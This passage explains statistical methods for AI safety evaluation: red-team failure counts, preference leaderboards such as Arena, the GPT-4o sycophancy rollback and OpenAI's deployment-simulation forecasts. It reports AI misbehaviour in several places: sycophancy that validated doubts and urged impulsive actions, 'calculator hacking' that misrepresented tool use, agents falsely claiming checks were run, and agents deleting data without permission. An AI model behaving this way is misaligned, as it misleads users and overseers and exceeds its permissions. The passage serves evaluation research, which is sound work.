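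Failure types also lack natural boundaries. A fuzzer can record which path an input took, but there is no such test for whether a jailbreak in French and its German translation are the same failure. If the evaluator with 12 one-off types decides that they are really four types that each appeared three times, the estimated chance of a new type falls from 1.2% to zero. If Teams A and B decide that 15 of their failures match instead of 12, the estimated total falls from 100 to 80.

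Evaluators must agree on what counts as a failure before they can count types or overlaps. In Anthropic's cyber tests, outside experts reported breaking the safeguards in 11 of the 22 task-model pairs they tried. Anthropic found that in nine of these, the experts had used a less protected model to write or run some of the attack code, so only two counted under its stricter definition.

A new attack method also changes which failures people can find. On 124 cyber tasks, Anthropic's previous best automated system succeeded on 75, while the newer Anvil succeeded on 118 with a similar budget. Repeated runs of the older system could have shown how many more failures it was likely to find, but not how many Anvil would find. Similarly, biologists who set traps only during the day can't estimate how many night-flying moths they are missing, however large their sample.

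### Designs that help

Red-teamers can get closer to independent draws by counting whole sessions instead of messages. In a separate test of whether models would reveal their hidden reasoning, Anvil sent about 132,000 requests in 649 sessions. If each session starts with the same instructions and no memory of the others, *n* is 649. One session may reveal several types of failure, and Böhme includes a version of the method for tests that can belong to several species. There, *f*₁ is the number of types that appeared in exactly one session, and *f*₁/*n* estimates the average number of new types in the next session. If 12 types had each appeared in only one of the 649 sessions, the estimate would be about one new type per 54 further sessions.

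Random attacks from a defined set, like the 1,000 combinations in FAR.AI's test, fit the assumption even better. If the researchers sorted the 63 combinations that worked on Grok 4.5 into types, they could estimate the chance that the next random combination would reveal a new type. The estimate would cover only attacks that people can build from that toolkit.

For capture-recapture, the teams should work on the same model version and the same tasks, without sharing notes. The organisers should write the rules for sorting failures beforehand, and whoever matches the failures should not know which team found them. The organisers should also keep duplicate reports, since the method depends on them.

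Separating easy failures from hard ones reduces the bias, but it also shows how little the data can establish. In the example with 500 failures, the average counts for the hard ones would give 24 × 16 / 0.8 = 480, which is correct. But 0.8 is only the average number of hard failures that both teams find. Nearly half the time they would have none in common, and the formula would give infinity.

Few red-team reports include the counts that these methods need. More often, they give how much testing was done and the outcome. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), for example, reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming in which no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. To estimate what those testers missed, a reader would need a list of the distinct weaknesses they found and the number of independent sessions or teams that found each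 one.

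## What preference comparisons say about safety

A preference comparison shows which of two responses a rater thinks is better. Both responses could be failures, or neither, whereas a red-teamer tries to determine whether a single response is a failure. Evaluators combine many preference comparisons into a ranking of models. The ranking shows which models raters prefer and by how much, but not how often any model fails.

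### From votes to scores

The evaluator chooses a prompt, or on a public site the rater does. Two models respond with their names hidden, and the rater picks a response. Simply counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents, so rankings often use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model a score, β, and predicts votes from the difference between two scores:

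$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B)}}$$

This is the same curve as in item response theory, with an opposing model in place of a test question. A program finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) scales its ratings so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time. If raters prefer model A to model B in 64 of 100 votes, and B to model C in 64 of 100, each gap is 100 points. A therefore leads C by 200 points and should beat it 76% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

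Adding the same constant *c* to every model's score changes none of the predictions, because the difference between A and B, (β_A + *c*) − (β_B + *c*), is still β_A − β_B. The votes therefore determine only the differences between models' scores, and the platform has to set the zero point by convention. A score of 1,500 could belong to a very safe model or a very dangerous one. If every model on the site began giving the same dangerous answer to some question, the votes on that question would not show it.

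The same argument applies if the models fall into two groups and nobody compares models across the groups. We could then add a constant to the scores of one group alone without changing any prediction that we can check against the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena, lists a connected network of comparisons among the method's assumptions.

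### A rater who cares only about harm

Imagine a rater who always prefers a harmless response to a harmful one, and otherwise chooses at random. Model A fails with probability *p*_A and the safer model B with probability *p*_B, independently of each other. B is sure to win when only A fails, and it wins half the time when both fail or neither does:

$$P(B\text{ wins})=p_A(1-p_B)+\tfrac12\bigl[p_Ap_B+(1-p_A)(1-p_B)\bigr]=\tfrac12+\frac{p_A-p_B}{2}$$

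The next table applies this to three pairs of models. The last column gives the smallest number of comparisons at which a 95% interval around the expected win rate excludes an even split.

| Failure rates | Safer model's win rate | Lead in points | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.1% | 50.45% | 3 | 47,000 |
| 10% and 0% | 55% | 35 | 380 |
| 90% and 80% | 55% | 35 | 380 |

Suppose raters prefer the safe response when only one of two models fails, and otherwise choose at random. A model that never fails then wins 55% of comparisons against one that fails 10% of the time. A model that fails 80% of the time has the same win rate against one that fails 90% of the time. A model that fails 0.1% of the time leads one that fails 1% of the time by only 3 Elo points.

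Even 47,000 comparisons would detect that reduction only about half the time, because the measured win rate is as likely to fall below 50.45% as above it. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 97,000 comparisons. Grading each response as harmful or harmless would give the same chance with roughly 1,100 responses from each model. Comparisons are so inefficient because neither response is harmful in almost 99% of the pairs, and in those pairs the rater chooses at random, which adds only noise.

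An evaluator could try to estimate a model's absolute failure rate by comparing it with a model whose failure rate is already known. If A is known to fail 1% of the time and B wins 50.45% of the votes, the formula puts B's failure rate at 0.1%. But after 47,000 comparisons, that estimate is still uncertain by about 0.9 percentage points either way, so B might be no safer than A. The calculation also requires raters to vote on harm alone.

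Real raters usually have reasons other than safety for their choices. Suppose model A is slightly more helpful than model B and wins 50.5% of the pairs in which both responses are harmless. That is enough for A to win more comparisons overall, even though it fails ten times as often as B.

### What comparisons measure well

Preference comparisons are more useful for qualities that cannot be checked against a correct answer, such as whether a model consoles a grieving user tactfully or explains a diagnosis clearly. It is hard to write a scoring rule for tact, and two people may mean different things by 7 out of 10, but most people can say which of two replies they would rather receive.

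Both models respond to the same prompt, so differences in difficulty between prompts add little noise. Comparisons are therefore good at detecting a relative change, such as a new version that has become ruder, provided the change affects a reasonable share of responses. In the bottom row of the table, a few hundred votes are enough to detect such a change.

Comparisons can also rank failures by severity, which a pass rate cannot do. An evaluator who uses comparisons to assess safety should tell raters to judge harm and should choose prompts on which models sometimes fail. If model A fails on 10% of dangerous requests and model B on 1%, B wins 54.5% of comparisons on those requests, and about 470 votes can distinguish that from an even split. If only 1 in 100 prompts is a dangerous request and the models never fail on the others, B's win rate falls to 50.045% and the number of votes needed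 rises to about 4.7 million.

### Ties and circular preferences

Allowing raters to declare a tie can remove much of the noise. Suppose a rater who judges only harm declares a tie whenever both responses are harmful or both are harmless. If the two models fail 1% and 0.1% of the time, only 1.1% of comparisons produce a winner, but the safer model wins 91% of those. About 1,000 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with 97,000 when ties aren't allowed.

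The safer model's lead then depends on how the evaluator counts ties. If each tie counts as half a win for both models, the lead is 3 points, as before. If the evaluator drops the ties, the lead is about 400 points. Both figures come from the same votes, so a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell how often the models differ.

Arena lets raters vote that both responses are bad, which could in principle provide the absolute failure rate that preferences alone don't. If raters used this option exactly when both responses were harmful, model A's failure rate would be the share of "both bad" votes plus the share of votes A lost. In practice, raters also use it for responses that are wrong or boring but harmless.

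Majority preferences can also be circular, and then no set of scores can reproduce them. Suppose that one rater cares most about safety and ranks three models A, B, C from best to worst. Another cares most about helpfulness and ranks them B, C, A, and a third cares most about style and ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If each pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry model gives A, B and C the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, when the actual split is two to one.

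A cycle, in which raters prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A, may be only noise if there are few votes, but with many votes it suggests that the models have different strengths. In that case, evaluators should report results separately for safety, helpfulness and style.

### When raters disagree

A 60% win rate for model A over model B could mean that every rater prefers A 60% of the time, or that 60% of raters always prefer A and the other 40% always prefer B. The Bradley-Terry scores are the same in both cases. In the second case, the evaluator should find out who the 40% are, since they might be people with eating disorders for whom A's diet advice is dangerous.

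In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, as a rater, agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Raters disagree partly because their tastes differ and partly because they make mistakes. If they mistakenly choose the harmful response in a fifth of the pairs that contain exactly one, the 50.45% win rate falls to 50.27%, and the number of comparisons needed rises from 47,000 to about 132,000. If they choose it more than half the time, the less safe model wins, and extra votes make the wrong ranking look more certain. Raters can err this often when the harmful response is more pleasant or more confident than the harmless one.

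Arena has measured one such conflict, between preference and factual accuracy. In July 2026, it acknowledged that votes may not reflect whether a response is true, because people rarely have time to check. It extracted more than 2 million checkable claims from the responses in about 130,000 comparisons on its text site and 40,000 on its search site. AI agents then searched the web and estimated the probability that each claim was true. By their estimates, about 87% of the claims on the text site and 89% on the search site were true.

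Models that voters preferred were only slightly more factual. Arena explains that a long answer full of factual claims may seem thorough and win the vote even if it contains more errors, while a refusal usually loses despite containing no false claims. Claude models were generally more popular than OpenAI's newest models, which were generally more factual.

Arena now offers a ranking that combines the two. The program chooses scores to minimise

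$$L(\beta)=(1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}}(\beta)+w\,L_{\text{facts}}(\beta)$$

Each *L* measures how badly the scores predict one set of results. For *L*_facts, the model with the more truthful claims counts as the winner. The weight *w* is 25% by default, a value not derived from the votes, and a model can still make up for false claims by being popular. The 87% figure is more informative about reliability than the combined score because it is an absolute level, based on judging claims one at a time rather than asking which response is better.

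An evaluator who has both preferences and separate harmlessness scores, like those clinicians gave in *Preferred, Not Safer*, can check whether the preferred response is also the safer one.

### AI models as raters

Developers often use a language model as the rater because it is cheaper and faster than people. Such raters tend to favour their own responses. A September 2026 study by Arena found that models prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. At that rate, if people chose a model's response in 40% of comparisons, the model would choose it in 68%.

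Part of this preference may be deserved. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that much of it is justified, because a stronger model often does write the better response. The bias did harm when the rater had answered incorrectly, because it then tended to prefer its own wrong answer. Arena's standard was human votes, which can also be wrong, so its 70% probably includes some cases in which the model was right.

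These findings matter more for safety than for mathematics, where answers can be checked against a key. If a model treats agreeing with a user's delusion as kind, it will probably make that mistake both when it answers and when it judges, and its preference for its own response will look like an improvement. Using a rater from another company helps only if that model has different faults. A better check is to have experts label some of the pairs and to count separately how often the model rater chooses the harmful response, which is the same kind of error as a grader missing a failure.

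### Whose votes, and on which models?

Arena's ranking reflects what its volunteer voters like on the questions they choose to ask. By June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes. That many votes is enough to rank popular models precisely, but it doesn't make the voters representative of patients, children or criminals.

Small changes to the site also affect the results. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 the company began counting votes from chats with one model that it had turned into comparisons between two. These chats had longer, harder prompts and involved more coding. Voters also favoured the response on the left and responses from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry formula to keep the biases from affecting models' scores.

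Singh and colleagues examined how models got onto the leaderboard. They combined data on about 2 million comparisons of 243 models from 42 developers, made between January 2024 and April 2025. Developers could test several versions of a model privately under false names, then release one and leave the other scores unpublished. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

Testing many versions raises the best score even if they are all equally good, because each measured score is partly luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same small model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models scored in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

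Arena replied that the 95% intervals for the identical models overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but a developer can still benefit from chance differences. Each interval extended about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. A developer who submitted two identical models and published only the higher score would gain about 6 points on average, and one who did the same with 27 would gain about 21.

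The two sides disagreed about how large the advantage is. Singh and colleagues simulated it, and their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one place and about 50 points from testing twenty in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions vary in quality, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation for 50 identical models gives 14 points, so Arena's figure is plausible for the part of the gain that comes from luck.

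The rest of the gain comes from real differences between versions, but choosing the version that visitors like best can make safety worse. If some versions flatter users more than others and visitors enjoy flattery, a developer who picks the top-ranked of 27 versions will tend to pick one that flatters more. The Decoder reports the platform's view that helping developers to satisfy millions of people's preferences is a good thing, which is reasonable if the aim is to find the most popular version.

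In April 2025, the leaderboard platform said that the Llama 4 model it had ranked was an experimental version customised for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). The platform then added the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard, because the first score did not measure that version.

Developers can also train models on Arena data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of this data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its results on other tasks improved little. This shows that training on a platform's prompts can improve results on similar prompts much more than results elsewhere. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a model as the rater, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain with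 human voters.

Another dispute was mostly about definitions. Arena objected to a paper's figure of under 9% for the share of data that went to open-source models, because its own statistics gave open models 40.9%. The paper's figure covers only fully open-source models. By the paper's count, models whose weights anyone can download received another 29.7%, which brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

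### What the platform changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations, and the platform revised its rules within a month. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) stated that all developers could test several versions. If a developer had tested more than ten at once, the score would be provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes after release. In September 2025, the platform extended this rule to any model it had tested anonymously. This table compares the recommendations with the April 2026 policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

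| Recommendation | Policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private result | Only the developer receives the result, and the score is preliminary at first if the model is later released |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed number |
| Remove equal shares of open and closed models | No such rule |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Usually equal chances, with exceptions such as new and leading models |
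| List all the models removed | A public list |

Waiting for new votes largely corrects the inflation in a score that comes from choosing a version that got lucky. If the chosen version has 2,000 votes from before its release and 2,000 from after, pooling them halves the inflation, and using only the new ones removes it. If a developer wants a score listed before a model's public release, Arena also requires it to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. The rules for anonymous tests don't require this.

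Arena says it reweights the votes so that unequal sampling doesn't bias the scores. The reweighting corrects for how often each pair of models was compared, but it can't supply the results of unpublished versions or change what the voters were judging.

In October 2026, Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions in which AI agents carried out tasks. It covers failures such as deleting files without permission or claiming to have run checks that were never run. A user who doesn't notice that a claimed check was never run might well vote for that agent.

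### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest public example of a preference signal that missed a safety problem is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about users' mental health and emotional reliance on the model.

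The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and newer data. OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding responses that score well on several signals, and the update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the new signal had probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse, because user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

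Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the new version behaved:

| Test | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good results, including on behaviour, but no test for sycophancy |
| A live trial (an A/B test) with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers who talked with the model | Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy |

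OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a release, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users. Sycophancy put ordinary users at risk when they asked for advice. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The measured results were good, but OpenAI had to decide whether the experts' impressions were reason enough to hold back the update. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday, April 27, its own monitoring and users' reactions had shown that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

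### Why approval missed the fault

Unlike most safety tests, the live trial took its inputs from people using ChatGPT for their own purposes, so the test distribution *Q* should have been close to the deployment distribution *P*. But the trial recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two responses and patterns of use. These measure whether people liked the model, and collecting more of them would not supply the verdict *h* on whether a response was harmful.

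Suppose that 5% of the new version's responses are sycophantic and none of the old version's are. Users prefer the sycophantic response 60% of the time, and choose at random when neither response is sycophantic. The new version then wins 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 60%, or 50.5% of comparisons. That is two standard errors above an even split with 40,000 comparisons, and ten with a million. The larger trial would therefore make the new version look more clearly better, even though it is worse. A grader who could recognize sycophancy would find about 25 cases in 500 of the new version's responses.

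Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were part of both the reward in training and the evidence in the live trial. If the model had learned to earn approval by agreeing with people, that would have counted as success in the trial. An independent check would have needed a signal that the training had not rewarded.

User ratings can also miss delayed harm. A user can rate a response within seconds, but bad advice about a job or relationship may take months to do harm. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A short trial would miss these effects even if every user rated every response honestly.

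There were few expert testers, and their conversations were not a random sample. They came closer to identifying the problem because they judged whether the model behaved as it should, not whether they enjoyed its answers. This doesn't prove that a vague feeling should usually stop a release. OpenAI has not said how often its testers feel that something is off in a model that turns out to be fine, so we can't tell how strong a warning their unease was.

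### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said that it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was indirect measurements or testers' judgements and live trials looked good. It planned to give more weight to interactive testing, improve its offline tests and live trials, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It promised to announce even small updates, with their known limitations, and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction in training.

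The sycophancy tests address the fault most directly, because they grade the response itself instead of measuring whether users approve of it. They will catch only the kinds of sycophancy their designers thought of. Volunteers who try a model early may notice other problems, if OpenAI asks them what went wrong and not only whether they liked it. Long-term satisfaction is a better signal than an instant rating, but someone who has come to depend on a flattering model may be satisfied with it for years.

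## Predicting behaviour after release from past conversations

OpenAI's live trial of the GPT-4o update took its inputs from real use, but it measured approval instead of harm, and it exposed users to an untested model. A developer can avoid both problems by giving the new model conversations that people have already had with the old one, then grading its responses for specific faults. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested this method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

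### How the simulation works

A program draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It cuts off each conversation after the chosen message. The new model then writes the next response, under conditions as close as possible to those in ChatGPT. If someone asked the old model four questions and the program drew the third, the new model would see the first three questions and the old model's answers to the first two.

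Next, an automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer isn't yet tracking, and the developer adds any important ones to its list. For each kind on the list, the developer finalises the instructions for a grader (here another model) and uses the share of responses it flags as the forecast. After release, the developer applies the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compares the rates with the forecasts.

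Williams and colleagues write *r*(*X*→*Y*) for the rate at which model *X* misbehaves when it continues conversations from model *Y*, and *r*(*X*) for its rate in real use. The forecast is that

$$r(X)\approx r(X\to Y)$$

The test distribution *Q* is thus a recent version of the deployment distribution *P*. The linking assumption is that people will use the new model much as they used the old one, and that the simulation reproduces the conditions in which the new model will run. Real conversations also give the model few signs that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests and 5.4% of real ones.

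### Sample size and detection

Unlike a benchmark, a random sample of conversations tends to include situations in proportion to how often they occur, including ones that nobody anticipated. A developer can then miss a fault in the sampled kind of traffic only if the sample is too small to contain it or the audit and graders fail to notice it.

Williams and colleagues calculated what their audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 could rule out. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds of misbehaviour, and that the audit would notice any kind with at least ten examples in the sample. To keep the total risk of missing one below 5%, they allowed each kind a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times:

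$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(N,\theta)<10]\le \frac{0.05}{10}$$

Here *N* is the number of conversations and θ is the rate of the misbehaviour. With *N* = 700,000, the condition holds for any rate above about 1 in 35,000. The audit found nothing new, so under these assumptions GPT-5.4 had no new kind of misbehaviour more common than that. If the audit needed 100 examples to notice a pattern, the threshold would be about 1 in 5,500.

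There is little evidence about how well the audit detects new faults. The best evidence comes from calculator hacking, a fault that appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release and found that the audit would have caught this fault before release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so this doesn't show that the audit would catch a rare or subtle fault.

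A simulation also lacks users' responses to the new model's answers. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how a model can find unknown faults from the way users respond to them.

### How good the forecasts were

The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. They filed forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release, then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on April 20. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight.

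They compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts from real use that had made earlier models misbehave. They checked whether each method correctly predicted a rise or a fall in each of nine categories of disallowed content over three releases.

| Cases | Simulation correct | Challenging prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
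| The same, leaving out extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All changes, however small | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The middle row, calculated from the published results, shows how much the extremism category affects the comparison. None of the models failed on any challenging prompt about extremism, so that test predicted no change in any of the three releases, and the researchers counted all three predictions as errors. Those errors reflect a real weakness of a test that models always pass, but in the other categories the simulation's lead comes from only two cases.

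The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the predicted and real rates across 60 forecasts.

### Assuming that nothing changes

A high correlation is easy to get when some faults are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 invented facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and anyone who had seen the previous model's rates would have expected a large difference. GPT-5.4's published rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and 0.87 with GPT-5.2's rates, and the median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

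The researchers had predicted, in a hypothesis they registered in advance, that their forecasts would beat the previous model's rates. They scored each forecast with

$$\text{loss}(p)=-\frac{1}{N}\bigl[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\bigr]$$

where *p* is the forecast rate and *K* is the number of failures among *N* real responses. The loss is lower when the forecast makes the observed count more probable. The forecasts had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average loss was slightly higher. The test gave a *p*-value of 0.66, which provides no support for the hypothesis.

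Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it mattered more. It had a smaller error than an assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. This is encouraging, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change. The comparison also favours the simulation, because assuming no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each of those 11 categories.

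This loss gives most weight to common faults. The forecast for invented facts was 2.5 times too low and the one for extremism was 3.5 times too low, but the error on invented facts adds about 40 times as much to the loss. A developer who worries more about extremism might reasonably use a different loss.

The researchers also predicted that the simulation would beat rates estimated from the challenging prompts. It did so in six of nine categories, with a *p*-value of 0.047. They don't treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the prompt-based estimates after seeing the real rates.

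### The largest miss

The forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been much closer. The forecasts had a higher average loss than the old rates did, and this error was the second-largest contributor to the difference, after the error on invented facts.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations that people had had with GPT-5.4 itself. This separates the error into two factors:

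$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}$$

The left side is the forecast divided by the real rate. The middle fraction compares simulated and real responses to the same kind of conversation, so it measures the error caused by the simulated environment, such as a search tool that behaves differently. The last fraction keeps the environment the same and changes only the conversations, so it measures the error caused by changed inputs. These errors can cancel. If the environment halved a rate and the older conversations doubled it, the forecast would match the real rate by luck.

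Most of the large errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator-hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the live version of ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this.

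A developer can measure environment error before a release by simulating the model already in use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does this with GPT-5.5 and reports a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. It then compares simulations of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same conversations. The ratio between the two models' fault rates is still right if the environment makes a fault look five times too rare in both, but wrong if the environment affects them differently.

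By this comparison, OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses and that disallowed mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm in each category and didn't correct for the number of categories, so ten categories with no real change could produce about one false alarm. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much, and a forecast can be tested only if the developer can still measure the same thing after release.

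### What old conversations leave out

The forecasts for ChatGPT cover only part of its use. The researchers excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out other products, including OpenAI's programming interface. Someone planning a crime might well choose a temporary chat, so rates of misuse could be higher in the excluded conversations.

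If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, people will send requests that no old conversation contains, which can also make a forecast wrong. Suppose a forecast of 10 faults per 100,000 messages is correct for familiar uses, but 2% of messages after release are of a new kind, with a fault rate of 1%, or 1,000 per 100,000. The real rate would be 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 1,000, or about 30 per 100,000, three times the forecast. The GPT-5 releases don't test this well, because people used the models in fairly similar ways.

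Ordinary use also changes. In the median category, the misbehaviour rate varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions may have caused some of this variation. The researchers now think it may be better to sample only the most recent conversations.

The simulation tests a single response from the new model, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. If the old model had resisted a user's delusion for ten turns, the new model would start from a conversation that already challenged the delusion. The new model might have encouraged the delusion from the beginning, and the simulation would miss this. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates in early experiments, but this requires a model to simulate the user too, which it can do only approximately.

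OpenAI says it can't expect to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages with samples of the size it used. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. A form of importance sampling might help estimate such low rates, but developers would still need red-teaming to find failures that past conversations don't trigger.

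### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators usually can't see a developer's private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users of older OpenAI models had agreed to make public. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

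Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. This accuracy is enough to distinguish a fault that occurs once in 1,000 responses from one that occurs once in 100,000, but not to show whether a new version has halved a failure rate. WildChat conversations also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about its real rate, although people had written them more than a year before that model existed.

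Developers rarely publish a model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working out a response, which also makes prediction harder for outsiders. Without the trace, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a grader that can't see a model's doubts can't easily tell that the model hid them.

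WildChat conversations are a poor basis for predicting how agents will behave. Sheahan and Carroll report prediction errors about 37 times as large for six categories related to tool use or longer tasks as for the other categories. About two thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

An outside evaluator can still use WildChat to compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave the same 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag responses as misaligned. Eleven of the models had also been compared using Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates test conversations, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical (correlation 0.97). The agreement is surprising because Petri is used to test for severe problems such as deception and attempts to avoid oversight. Sheahan and Carroll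 suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as false statements. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, might also have favoured OpenAI's models. Sheahan and Carroll got nearly the same ranking with a different judge, but it was also an OpenAI model.

Outsiders can't find out how far such estimates are from the real rates unless a developer publishes those rates. OpenAI has compared the two for its own models, but other companies' models may behave differently on conversations that people had with ChatGPT.

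### Simulating tools for agents

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. Giving an untested model access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. But testers usually can't copy every outside system as it stood during the original task.

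Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. If the new agent ran the same command as the old one, the simulator could return the same result. If the new agent ran a different command, the simulator could often try it on the copied code.

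They tested the simulator on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A stronger judge might do better. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the judge, picked the simulated continuation 42% of the time for simulations of itself and 42.6% for simulations of GPT-6 Astra.

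Realistic tool responses matter only if they lead to realistic behaviour. When the researchers ran GPT-5.4 in simulations of tasks it had really done, it showed misaligned behaviour at close to the real rates. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take actions to which a reasonable user would strongly object, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when its employees used the model.

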